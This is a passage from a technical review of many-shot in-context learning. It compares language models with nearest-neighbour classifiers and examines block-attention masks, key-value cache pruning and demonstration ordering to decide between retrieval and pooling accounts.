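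Other work finds declines on different kinds of task. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that gains level off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, after which performance falls for some combinations of model and training text. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), extra demonstrations at first helped with reasoning problems but eventually made performance worse than with no demonstrations. Length alone was enough to cause the drop.

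Zou and colleagues' results on their five similar-sample tasks suggest that when a longer prompt lowers scores, the cause is often the model rather than the demonstrations. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the average score of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 78.5 to 65.6, while that of Qwen2-72B stayed at 77.5, even though both models had the same kinds of examples available.

One possible cause is that many poor matches together draw attention away from the closest ones. A model that relies on retrieving similar examples could then fail to retrieve them, and removing the poor matches would help. Removing them could also help a model that pools information from all the examples, if the extra text interferes with its estimate of the task.

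This matters for the keep-only test because the prompt with the closest 10% of demonstrations is also only a tenth as long. If a model handles long prompts badly, the benefit of a shorter prompt can hide the loss of useful evidence. This is probably a minor problem at 64,000 tokens for the two models that Zou and colleagues tested, since neither model's performance had begun to decline at that length. At 128,000 tokens, it could make it seem that Llama-3.1-70B didn't need the other 90% of demonstrations when the model had actually failed to use them. Padding the short prompt to full length with irrelevant text would separate the two effects.

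## Comparing models with nearest-neighbour classifiers

The retrieval account predicts that a language model will be about as accurate as a k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) and make many of the same mistakes. To label a query, kNN turns each text into a vector, finds the k demonstrations closest to the query, and returns their most common label.

### What a fair comparison needs

The classifier should have exactly the demonstrations in the model's prompt and a suitable measure of similarity. General-purpose sentence embeddings tend to put texts on the same subject close together, so a positive and a negative review of the same film may be neighbours. kNN would then classify sentiment poorly, even if the model finds neighbours well by some other measure.

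The retrieval account doesn't fix the value of k. A sharp attention head acts like a one-neighbour rule, and Wu and Cao proved that a single attention layer can't reliably take a vote among three or more neighbours, so it makes sense to test several values. If k equals the number of demonstrations, every demonstration gets one vote and kNN returns the most common label in the prompt. Researchers should also compare the model with kNN at several prompt lengths, because a model that matches kNN with ten demonstrations may not match it with a thousand.

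Equal accuracy doesn't mean that two classifiers behave alike. Cohen's kappa measures how often they give the same answer, corrected for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of queries on which they agree. To get p_e, multiply the shares of the two classifiers' answers that carry a given label, and add up these products over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each label 100 film reviews, half of them positive. Both are right 80 times and both answer "positive" half the time, so p_e is 0.5:

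| A's and B's mistakes | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Unrelated | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Never on the same review | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60% | 0.20 |

Kappa doesn't correct for the agreement that comes from both classifiers usually being right. If both were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, kappa would be 0.64. A high kappa is therefore evidence of similar behaviour only if it is higher than unrelated mistakes would give.

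### Up to 30 retrieved examples

In a study from January 2026, Narnoli and Surdeanu compared three language models with kNN and logistic regression, which fits one weighted formula to all the examples. For each query, they used Sentence-BERT, a sentence-embedding model, to find the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training examples, and gave every method the same examples.

Their datasets were AG News (news in four topics), News Category (ten topics), AuTexTification (whether a person or a machine wrote a text), Implicit Prompts (whether a prompt is offensive), SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews) and SemEval-2019 (posts labelled positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant). The table gives accuracy with ten examples, and the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and kNN:

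| Dataset | kNN | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| News Category | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| AuTexTification | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
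| SemEval-2019 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

AG News gives the strongest evidence that GPT-4o-mini and kNN behave alike. If the labels are equally common, unrelated mistakes would give a kappa of about 0.72. The observed kappa is higher, so the two methods tend to misclassify the same articles. On SST-2, the observed kappa of 0.44 is not far above the 0.37 or so that unrelated mistakes would give. News Category is harder to interpret. Its reported kappa of 0.67 is about what unrelated mistakes would give, but other figures in the paper imply that the two methods agreed on 84% of queries, which would make kappa about 0.8.

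AuTexTification is a real case of nearly equal accuracy with almost no agreement, though every method's accuracy was close to chance. Implicit Prompts shows why agreement must be corrected for chance. GPT-4o-mini and kNN gave the same answer to about 93% of queries, but kappa was only 0.33 because both nearly always answered "offensive".

On SST-2, adding examples did little to close the gap between kNN and GPT-4o-mini. From 1 to 30 examples, kNN improved from 0.68 to 0.73, while GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0.92. On SemEval-2019, GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.58 to 0.74 and logistic regression from 0.39 to 0.63, but kNN reached only 0.47.

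### Relevance and prior knowledge

Narnoli and Surdeanu propose that models behave like kNN when the examples are relevant to the query, and otherwise rely on what they learned in training. To test this, they had a person judge the relevance of the examples for 50 queries per dataset. With ten examples, 79% were relevant on AG News, 60% on SST-2 and 21% on SemEval-2019. Across the six datasets, the correlation between relevance and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with kNN, measured by kappa, was 0.73 with ten examples and 0.80 with twenty.

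A correlation over six datasets is weak evidence, and even 0.80 falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold. Implicit Prompts also doesn't fit the pattern well, since 76% of its examples were relevant but its kappa was low.

The evidence for prior knowledge is better. Narnoli and Surdeanu compared the models' answers with no examples to their answers with ten poor examples. GPT-4o-mini's two sets of answers had a kappa of at least 0.60 on five of the six datasets, so poor examples often changed little. Llama and Qwen were less consistent. On AG News, GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.86, about the same as its agreement with kNN. It may therefore have classified most of the articles correctly from prior knowledge, and agreed with kNN because kNN was also usually right.

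Prompts in which all the examples have the same label are a more direct test, because any weighted vote must return that label. On SST-2 with ten examples, 26% of queries had such prompts, and GPT-4o-mini gave the other label for about one in eight of them. On Implicit Prompts, Qwen did not give the shared label 64% of the time. In those cases, the models' answers evidently did not come from a vote among the examples, whether weighted by similarity or equally.

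### What "closer to kNN" means here

Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that the models behave more like kNN than like logistic regression. Averaging the kappas they report for the six datasets gives:

| Model | kNN, 10 examples | Logistic regression, 10 examples | kNN, 20 examples | Logistic regression, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
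| Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

These values come from 50 queries per dataset, so a difference of 0.02 amounts to about four answers out of 300. The comparison also puts logistic regression at a disadvantage, because it learned from weighted word counts in ten or twenty short texts, while kNN used neighbours chosen by Sentence-BERT. Even so, on SemEval-2019, where extra examples helped GPT-4o-mini most, all three models agreed more with logistic regression than with kNN at both prompt lengths.

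Another problem with treating these results as evidence for retrieval is that the kNN classifier gave all 10 or 20 examples in the prompt an equal vote. This is the simplest way to pool examples within a prompt. A version that gave closer examples more weight had almost the same accuracy.

The study used Sentence-BERT to retrieve each query's demonstrations from training sets of about 6,600 to 120,000 examples. It therefore can't show which demonstrations a model would rely on in a long prompt of randomly chosen examples, where most have little to do with the query.

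### Predicting numbers

Numerical prediction distinguishes kNN from rule-fitting more sharply, because kNN can only average the outputs it has seen. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave language models 50 input-output pairs from a mathematical function and asked for the output of a new input. The inputs had labels like "Feature 0", which didn't indicate what the numbers meant.

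Some models came close to recovering the function. On a linear function with three inputs, only one of which mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, close to the 0.12 of linear regression, the ideal method for this task. GPT-4 had an average error of 2.26, and a random forest (an average over many decision trees) had 5.32. Across six linear tasks, Claude 3 Opus ranked about 8th on average among some fifty methods, while three standard versions of kNN averaged between 29th and 33rd.

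The researchers then asked whether the models were "just better KNN". They built 70 versions of kNN by combining seven values of k from 1 to 11, two ways of weighting the neighbours and five measures of distance. They ran each method 100 times per function. On every function but one, the nine best methods were all language models. The exception was Friedman #1, a standard test function:

y = 10 sin(π x₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄

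Here only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all the kNN versions, even though fifty examples cover a five-dimensional space so thinly that kNN had no close neighbours to rely on.

kNN also did well on data from two randomly initialised neural networks, which the comparison with 70 versions seems to leave out. The three standard versions had average ranks of 10 to 16, compared with 17 for Claude 3 Opus and 22.5 for GPT-4. The models therefore beat kNN on functions with a fairly simple formula, but lost that advantage when there was no simple formula to find.

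kNN does poorly on the linear tasks partly because its ordinary distance measures count useless inputs as much as useful ones. A model could do better by comparing examples only on the input that matters, but it would still have to pool information from many examples to work out which input that is. It would also be hard to get an error as small as 0.14 by averaging neighbours.

The models' own explanations don't help settle the question. When Claude 3 Opus explained its predictions, it sometimes described fitting a line, and once described averaging the two nearest neighbours. It identified one of those neighbours as example 54, but the prompt had only 50 examples. For another function, where the correct value was 30.86, its explanation led to a prediction of 40.69, but it answered 30.91 without an explanation.

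Nearest-neighbour baselines are more competitive on some other tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) tested models on functions that turn a list of zeros and ones into a yes or no. Vacareanu and colleagues note that Llama 2 and GPT-4 performed about as well as nearest-neighbour baselines in those tests.

### Separating learning from recall

A model can also beat kNN by recalling knowledge from training about what it is predicting. *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) measured this effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. ("Retrieval" in the title refers to this recall, not to finding similar examples.) The models predicted university admission chances, insurance costs and used-car prices from prompts with up to 100 examples. Some prompts named the inputs, such as "mileage", and others used generic labels such as "Feature 1".

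The models predicted better from examples with anonymous inputs than from knowledge alone, so they were learning from the numbers. Naming the inputs consistently improved their predictions further. But when the researchers kept the names and replaced the example outputs with random numbers, the predictions were worse than in any other condition, and adding more examples made them worse still. The random outputs evidently misled the models despite their knowledge of car prices.

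The benefit of prior knowledge seems to be largest in short prompts. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) compares five language models with three conventional methods on 20 datasets with named inputs. With five examples, the typical language model did better on 19 datasets. With 100 examples, it did better on only 10, and the median share of variance explained was almost the same, at 0.865 for the language models and 0.846 for the conventional methods.

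When short prompts show the names of inputs and labels, prior knowledge could account for most of the difference between a language model and kNN. A comparison in short prompts should therefore hide these names. Vacareanu and colleagues' functions meet this condition, but SST-2 does not.

### Hundreds of examples

Few curves extend to hundreds of demonstrations, partly because long prompts take a lot of computation. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 49 examples. *RELISH* (2026), another study of numerical prediction, stops at 128 because prompts of that length made its models about ten times slower.

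Vacareanu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 20 to 500 examples of five functions, and its predictions kept improving with more examples. Over all functions and prompt lengths, it beat a random forest in 92% of cases and gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, in 51%. But this comparison didn't include kNN.

*MachineLearningLM* does include kNN, on tables of data with the column names removed. The kNN classifier used eight neighbours and gave closer ones more weight. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

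| Demonstrations | kNN | Random forest | GPT-5-mini | o3-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| 16 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 53.9 | 63.1 |
| 64 | 65.9 | 71.4 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 70.0 |
| 512 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 75.3 |

GPT-5-mini started ahead of kNN, was level with it at 16 demonstrations, and was almost nine points behind at 512. The longer prompts contained closer neighbours and more evidence about the task, but the general-purpose models made little use of either, so these results don't favour either retrieval or pooling. The results also depend on the dataset. On one that uses radio signals to locate a device indoors, GPT-5-mini scored 61.4% with 512 demonstrations, while kNN scored 35.1%.

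The prompt format may also have held the general-purpose models back, because it rescaled every number to an integer from 0 to 999 and by default put 50 queries in each prompt. The last column shows a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained further on about three million artificial tables. This model improved steadily and stayed ahead of kNN throughout, so the same architecture can learn to use hundreds of rows.

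No published study of text classification appears to have made the most useful comparison, which is to give a language model and kNN the same several hundred random demonstrations and report how often they make the same mistakes. The evidence that models resemble kNN on text therefore comes from prompts with at most 30 examples, all similar to the query.

### Neighbours as the model sees them

The large gap on SST-2 could mean that the models don't work like kNN, or just that Sentence-BERT measures the wrong kind of similarity. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kNN Prompting*, provide evidence for the second possibility. They searched for neighbours using a language model's own output:

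1. They put a few demonstrations in a prompt and set the remaining labelled examples aside.
2. They added each of these examples to the prompt in turn, without its label, and saved the probability that the model gave to every possible next token.
3. They did the same with the query, found the three examples with the most similar probabilities, and took a vote among their true labels.

If p is the query's set of probabilities and p_i that of example i, the distance between them is

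D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / p_i(v)), summed over all tokens v

With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and eight labelled examples per class, this method scored 88.9% on SST-2, while ordinary prompting with the same number of examples scored 57.8%. Narnoli and Surdeanu's kNN scored 72% using the ten closest examples from a training set of 67,349. The test conditions differ, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-2's output is a much better guide to sentiment than Sentence-BERT's embeddings.

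This doesn't show that GPT-2 finds neighbours when it answers an ordinary prompt. If it did so as well as this method does, ordinary prompting should have been about as accurate. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the model's output probabilities, which separate the classes well but don't line up with the right label words. For example, a biased model might favour "positive" for every review, but more strongly for good ones. Comparing the query with labelled examples corrects this bias.

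The SST-2 result supports their explanation. When Xu and colleagues used only the probabilities of the label words, accuracy was still 88.9%, so the method didn't need to find reviews that closely resembled the query. The neighbour method's advantage on SST-2 also shrank in larger models. With 128 examples per class available, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% with the neighbour method and 92.7% with ordinary prompting, which could fit only 16 per class.

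A match between a model and kNN run on the model's own output is weak evidence for retrieval, because that output already reflects the model's prediction for the query. A better test would run kNN on vectors from the layers before readout, where the model has encoded the texts but no label information has reached the query. If kNN also failed to match the model with these vectors, a poor choice of embedding would be a less likely explanation.

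The most informative queries would be those for which the accounts predict different labels. For example, the demonstration closest to a query might be about a pending card payment, while the query is closer to the average of the demonstrations about pending transfers than to the average of those about pending card payments. A model that copies its nearest neighbour would answer "pending card payment", and one that compares the query with class averages would choose the label for pending transfers. Such queries would distinguish the two models even if their overall accuracy were the same.

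## Whether examples must be read together: blocking attention between them

A language model can use earlier demonstrations when it encodes later ones, which a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot do. To test whether this improves accuracy, researchers block attention between demonstrations but let the query attend to all of them. Accuracy should drop sharply if the model pools information across demonstrations while encoding them, but only slightly if it retrieves similar demonstrations or waits to pool information until the query attends to them.

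### How the mask works

Bertsch and colleagues divided the prompt into blocks of b demonstrations and changed the attention mask, which determines the earlier positions that each token can attend to. Their mask lets a demonstration attend to the first block, which serves as the attention sink, to the two blocks before its own, and to anything earlier in its own block. In a prompt of 500 demonstrations with 50 per block, block 8 can attend to blocks 1, 6 and 7 and to itself, but not to blocks 2 to 5. The demonstrations keep their original position numbers.

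Each demonstration can still attend to many others. When b is 50, the first one in a block can attend to 150 others and the last one to 199 (4b − 1). If the 77 labels of Banking-77 are equally common, 150 random demonstrations cover about 86% of the labels and 199 cover about 93%. The experiment therefore tests whether encoding a demonstration requires attending to more than 150 to 199 others, not whether it requires attending to any.

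### Varying the block size and the number of blocks

Bertsch and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed and varied the block size, using Llama-2 with a 32,000-token window. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 demonstrations reached 95% of the accuracy of full attention, and blocks of a similar size were enough on the other datasets. With fewer than 10 demonstrations per block, accuracy was close to zero, even though the query could attend to every demonstration.

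In the other experiment, Bertsch and colleagues fixed the block size and compared a single block, which is an ordinary short prompt, with many blocks. When blocks held fewer than about 10 demonstrations, many blocks did worse than one. Above that size, adding blocks greatly raised accuracy. They infer that a demonstration needs a little context for its encoding to be informative, and that further gains come mainly from having more relevant examples to retrieve.

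Even with a fixed block size, the number of other demonstrations that each one can attend to directly grows at first. The limit is 9 in a single block of 10, and 39 once the prompt has four blocks. Some of the early gain from adding blocks could therefore come from better encoding. The limit stays at 39 from the fifth block onwards, so later gains are better evidence for Bertsch and colleagues' interpretation.

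In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou and colleagues argue that the comparison may be biased because block attention gives the model access to more demonstrations. It does in the second experiment, where many blocks together contain more demonstrations than one block, but the first experiment used the same demonstrations with and without the mask. Zou and colleagues also point out that the experiments cover only classification.

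### What each part of the mask contributes

Bertsch and colleagues tried several masks on Banking-77, using the Llama-2 model with an 80,000-token window and 500 demonstrations in blocks of 50. The middle column below is a calculation from the masks. It gives the share of all pairs of demonstrations in which the later one can still attend to the earlier one:

| Blocks a demonstration can attend to | Pairs still connected | Accuracy |
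|---|---|---|
| All earlier blocks and its own | 100% | 80.04% |
| First, two previous and own | 58% | 77.51% |
| First, one previous and own | 44% | 75.12% |
| First and own | 28% | 62.15% |
| One previous and own | 28% | 51.16% |
| Own only | 10% | 18.72% |

In a prompt of this length, Bertsch and colleagues' mask leaves more than half of the pairs connected, which makes the loss of 2.5 points less surprising. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are connected. Access to the first block and access to the previous block keep the same number of pairs connected, but accuracy differs by 11 points.

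Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on all five datasets, with the 32,000-token Llama-2 and between 800 and 1,150 demonstrations. The replication isn't independent, since Bertsch is one of its authors and Xiao is an author of the 2025 version of the first paper. Accuracy was:

| Dataset | Full attention | First, previous and own | First and own | Own only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-77 | 81% | 80% | 34% | 2% |
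| Clinic-150 | 85% | 80% | 33% | 2% |
| NLU | 86% | 82% | 27% | 6% |
| TREC | 93% | 91% | 24% | 21% |
| TREC-fine | 76% | 76% | 17% | 15% |

The mask with the first and previous blocks again does well, and Xiao and colleagues report that it also reduces performance only slightly at 90,000 tokens, where a Banking-77 prompt holds 2,400 demonstrations and the mask leaves only about 14% of pairs connected. This is much stronger evidence that long-range attention between demonstrations is unnecessary than the 500-demonstration test provided.

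The other masks do even worse than before. On Banking-77, letting each block attend only to itself and the first block gave 34%, compared with 62% in the earlier test. That test used a different version of Llama-2 and ten blocks instead of sixteen. Xiao and colleagues conclude that this mask works well only with fewer than four blocks. But with two blocks it is identical to full attention, and with three it only stops the third block from attending to the second.

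### Why the simpler masks fail

The TREC results suggest that these failures have some cause other than a need to read demonstrations together. When demonstrations can attend only to the first block and their own, the model encodes the first two blocks exactly as it would in an ordinary prompt, so the query can attend to 100 normally encoded demonstrations. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, a prompt of 100 demonstrations was enough for this version of Llama-2 to reach at least 88% on TREC. It scored 24% when the prompt included another 950 demonstrations encoded under the mask.

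The additional demonstrations must have actively hurt accuracy. If their encodings were only less informative, the model should still have been able to use the first 100, unless the rest took nearly all of its attention. More likely, the mask produced vectors unlike any that arose in training, and these disrupted readout. Small blocks may fail for the same reason, since adding more of them also lowered accuracy.

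Under the class account, small blocks may also fail because the mask can hide the repeated labels that Gao and Gao's repeat signal depends on. With one demonstration per block, each can attend to at most three others, and on Banking-77 the chance that any of them shares its label is about 4%. With ten per block, the chance is 32% to 40% in all but the first few blocks, and with fifty it is 86% to 93%. However, TREC has only six labels, so nearly every demonstration in a block of 50 can attend to an earlier copy of its own label, and missing repeats can't explain why accuracy collapsed there.

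### Information can pass along a chain of blocks

Even the successful mask doesn't fully separate distant blocks, because information can move through the blocks between them. In one layer, block 4 can take information from block 2, and in the next layer, block 6 can take that information from block 4. At this rate of two blocks per layer, information from block 2 could reach block 10 in four layers in the test with 500 demonstrations, and Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. This calculation from the published mask shows only that such a chain is possible, not that the model uses one.

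Some evidence suggests that models pass information between neighbouring demonstrations. In Gemma-2 2B, Bakalova and colleagues found that the encoding of a demonstration draws particularly on the one just before it. A mask that allows attention between neighbouring blocks leaves nearly all of those connections intact. Their prompts had at most ten demonstrations, so they can't show whether information survives many such steps.

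Long prompts make a chain across the whole prompt less plausible. At 90,000 tokens, Xiao and colleagues' Banking-77 prompt has 48 blocks, and passing information from the second block to the last would take 23 layers. For NLU, with 69 blocks, it would take 34 layers, two more than Llama-3.1-8B has. The model also has to finish encoding a demonstration before the query can use it. But a shorter chain can still be useful. Five layers can bring in information from the previous 500 demonstrations, as many as Llama-2 needs to get close to its best accuracy on most of these datasets.

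The mask that lets each demonstration attend only to the first block and its own block breaks the chain completely, because the first block can't receive anything from later ones. Accuracy is much lower under this mask, as expected if the chain matters. But the mask also removes the direct connections to neighbouring blocks and seems to disrupt the model in other ways, so the loss can't be attributed to the chain alone. A cleaner test would use the same mask with 100 demonstrations per block. After the first block, each demonstration could then attend to between 100 and 199 others, roughly as many as under the successful mask, but with no chain between blocks.

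### Models that learn to read blocks separately

If the simpler masks fail because they are unfamiliar, training a model with them should help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, provide evidence from newer models. They used LongBench, a set of tasks on long texts, and let each block attend only to itself, while the final part of the prompt could attend to everything. The table compares Qwen3-8B, which had no training with the mask, with Tulu 3, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that researchers had trained further in an earlier study to work with blocks:

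| Model and attention | Few-shot tasks | Questions on several documents | Summarisation | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full | 35.6 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, own block only | 24.1 | 17.9 | 22.8 | 3.7 |
| Tulu 3, full | 38.2 | 42.1 | 25.2 | 65.7 |
| Tulu 3 after block training, own block only | 45.3 | 34.3 | 24.9 | 12.2 |

Without training, Qwen3-8B lost about a third of its few-shot score. After training, Tulu 3 did better on few-shot tasks with separate blocks than the original did with full attention. Some of that gain may come from the additional training data rather than the mask, because the data included questions from TriviaQA, one of LongBench's few-shot tasks. Even after training, the synthetic score stayed far below its level with full attention.

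Where the prompt is cut into blocks also matters. When Li and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's prompts at random spaces between words, the few-shot score was 10.5. Cutting at random line breaks gave 22.3, close to the 24.1 they got with a model trained to find sensible boundaries. Cuts at line breaks are less likely to fall inside a demonstration and separate an input from its label. Much of the damage from block attention can therefore come from splitting demonstrations, which Bertsch and colleagues avoided by keeping each one whole.

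*Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, the 2025 paper that introduced this kind of training, reports results comparable to full attention on 11 benchmarks, including some for in-context learning. Li and colleagues found that the method doesn't generalise well to other kinds of task, so they instead trained the model to imitate its own behaviour under full attention. They also put special tokens at the start of each block, because attention there is highly abnormal. This abnormality is further evidence that the simplest masks put ordinary models in unfamiliar conditions.

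These results show that a transformer can learn to use demonstrations it has encoded separately, but not that ordinary models encode them separately or that hundreds of short classification examples would give the same result. Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, seems to be the newest model that anyone has tested with the kind of mask Bertsch and colleagues used and thousands of demonstrations.

*Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models* (2026) avoids unfamiliar masks by splitting the demonstrations into chunks, running the model on each chunk separately, and combining the outputs. Each run is an ordinary short prompt, and no information can pass between chunks. With 32 demonstrations, using two or four chunks consistently outperformed a single prompt in all the models tested. On those tasks, at least, demonstrations in different chunks didn't need to be read together. Using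 the same method with chunks of 50 banking questions would be a good test of the many-shot case.

### Why the mask can't count votes

Under block attention, the query can still read every demonstration. A model that encodes its demonstrations separately should therefore still work under block attention, whether it then copies one label or averages 300. So Bertsch and colleagues' results are evidence against pooling across the whole prompt during encoding, but they don't show whether the model retrieves or pools at readout.

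Bertsch and colleagues became more cautious on this point in their later abstract. In the abstract of the 2024 workshop version, they concluded that most of the gain "comes from attending back to similar examples rather than task learning". In the 2025 abstract, they dropped that claim and concluded that long prompts "may not require long-context attention for encoding the demonstration set at all", which is closer to what the mask tests. However, in the body of the 2025 paper, they still attribute the benefit of long prompts largely to retrieval when the model makes its prediction.

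### Limiting what the query can read

To learn about readout, researchers have to restrict the query instead. Xiao and colleagues did this with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention, their system for reusing stored demonstrations:

1. The system divides the pool into random groups of 50, encodes them with the mask that includes the first and two previous blocks, and stores the keys and values.
2. For each query, it ranks the groups by BM25, treating the 50 demonstrations in each as a single text. It selects 30% of the pool and always includes the first group.
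3. It joins the stored keys and values of the selected groups and gives them new position numbers. The query attends only to these.

Across two models and five datasets, the system kept between 93% and 99% of the accuracy of the best method on each dataset, where the alternatives included the full prompt, freshly encoded similar demonstrations, and fine-tuning. To judge how demanding this test was, it helps to compare the number of demonstrations that the query read with the saturation points that Bertsch and colleagues measured for random prompts. These are the results for the 32,000-token Llama-2:

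| Dataset | Demonstrations in the pool | Demonstrations read | Saturation point | Accuracy, full prompt | Accuracy, 30% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 1,050 | about 315 | 100 | 93% | 91% |
| TREC-fine | 1,000 | about 300 | 250 | 76% | 77% |
| NLU | 1,150 | about 345 | 500 | 85% | 84% |
| Banking-77 | 800 | about 240 | 500 | 81% | 80% |
| Clinic-150 | 1,000 | about 300 | 750 | 86% | 80% |

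On TREC and TREC-fine, 300 random demonstrations would have been enough anyway. NLU and Banking-77 are more informative, because accuracy fell by only a point even though the query attended to fewer demonstrations than a random prompt needs. Choosing the right groups must have helped, unless the stored encodings also carried useful information from groups the query couldn't attend to. With Llama-3.1-8B and a pool three times as large, 30% is 720 to 1,035 demonstrations. Average accuracy was 90%, against 91% for the full prompt, but a random selection of that many demonstrations might have done almost as well.

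The results show that the query doesn't need to attend to the whole prompt, but it may still need more than a few close matches. The groups are random, and a group of 50 contains, on average, less than one demonstration with the right Banking-77 label, so most of the 240 demonstrations that the query attended to had little to do with it. A model that pooled evidence from all 240 could produce these results.

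Xiao and colleagues also compared groups with individually chosen demonstrations, this time selecting only 10% of the pool. With Llama-3.1-8B and the larger pool, the most similar individual demonstrations gave 90% accuracy when the model re-encoded them for each query, and whole groups gave 89%. Filling the prompt with similar examples improved accuracy by only about a point over choosing random groups that each happened to contain something relevant. The model might need only one close match, as retrieval suggests, or only a few hundred mostly unrelated examples.

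The same comparison measures the effect of encoding more directly. When the model reused stored keys and values for exactly the same demonstrations, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% for individual demonstrations, but only from 89% to 88% for groups. An individually selected demonstration was encoded alongside neighbours that the query usually can't read, while demonstrations selected as a group keep most of their neighbours. Reading demonstrations together seems to add a few points of accuracy here, far less than the collapse under the simpler masks would suggest.

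### Which demonstrations share a group, and in what order

Xiao and colleagues found that sorting demonstrations into clusters by BM25 similarity lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 76.4%, and accuracy on Banking-77 from 82.0% to 69.6%. Swapping a tenth of the demonstrations between clusters brought the average back up to 81.0%. If readout depended only on close matches, clustering should have helped, because each selected group would have contained more of them.

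This result is hard to explain if the model only retrieves demonstrations similar to the query. The model may encode a demonstration better when it can contrast it with different ones, and the same effect may appear when prompts are sorted by label. But clustering also limits which demonstrations the query can read. The selected clusters may cover too few labels, leaving the query without examples of the alternatives. The researchers could separate the two effects by still encoding the demonstrations in clusters but letting the query read all of them.

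Reversing the order of the stored groups lowered Llama-2's average accuracy from 83.4% to 79.4%, while reversing the groups and encoding them again lowered it only from 86.2% to 85.7%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that each group's encoding depends on the groups before it, which imposes a loose order on them. But arranging the stored groups from least to most relevant also broke the original order, and accuracy stayed at 83.5%, so dependence between groups can't be the only reason that reversal lowers accuracy.

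### Discarding most of the stored prompt

*RefineKV* (2026), a study of how to shrink a model's stored keys and values, includes a harsher test of readout. One of its comparison methods, streaming, keeps only the start of the prompt and the most recent tokens, whatever the query is about. Another, SnapKV, keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the end of the prompt, where the query is. With each limited to 10% of the stored tokens, average scores on HELMET were:

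| Method | Five in-context learning tasks | Four recall tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 77.0 | 91.6 |
| SnapKV, 10% | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| Streaming, 10% | 75.0 | 10.0 |

Under streaming, the model can hardly find specific facts, but it classifies almost as well as before. It can't be searching the whole prompt for the closest match, or pooling votes from the whole prompt at readout, because only the last tenth of the prompt remains, whatever the query is. The simplest explanation is that the last tenth already contained enough demonstrations.

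Another possibility is that the remaining demonstrations carry information from the discarded ones, since methods of this kind usually encode the full prompt before discarding anything. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the model only the last tenth of the prompt from the start and compare its accuracy with the streaming result. The in-context learning scores are also coarse, moving in steps of five points, as they would with only 20 queries per task. Under streaming, one task fell from 35 to 20 while another rose from 80 to 90.

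## What happens when examples are sorted by label

The order of the demonstrations affects a language model's answers, whereas a method that looks up similar demonstrations, or counts votes from all of them, gives the same answer in any order. As prompts grow, randomly reshuffling the demonstrations has less effect on language models, but sorting them by label has more.

### Random orders and orders by similarity

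On every dataset Bertsch and colleagues tested, shuffling the demonstrations changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. Part of this drop follows from the higher accuracy with 1,000 demonstrations. If two orders each give 90% right answers, they can disagree on at most 20% of queries, but if each gives 40%, they can disagree on all of them.

In 2026, Chung and colleagues tested newer models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, with up to 128 demonstrations in five random orders. Accuracy varied little across orders on classification tasks, but varied more on reasoning tasks. But stable accuracy can hide shifts on individual queries, as a stable average margin did in Gao and Gao's short prompts.

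Ordering by similarity to the query also seems to make no difference. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports these average scores on five classification datasets, apparently for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Order | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.539 |
| Most similar first | 0.534 |
| Most similar last, next to the query | 0.539 |

Similarly, Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling demonstrations ranked by relevance with BM25 did not significantly change performance on any dataset. These results suggest that models can use a close match wherever it is in the prompt, as retrieval requires, but pooling also predicts them.

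### A thousand examples in label order

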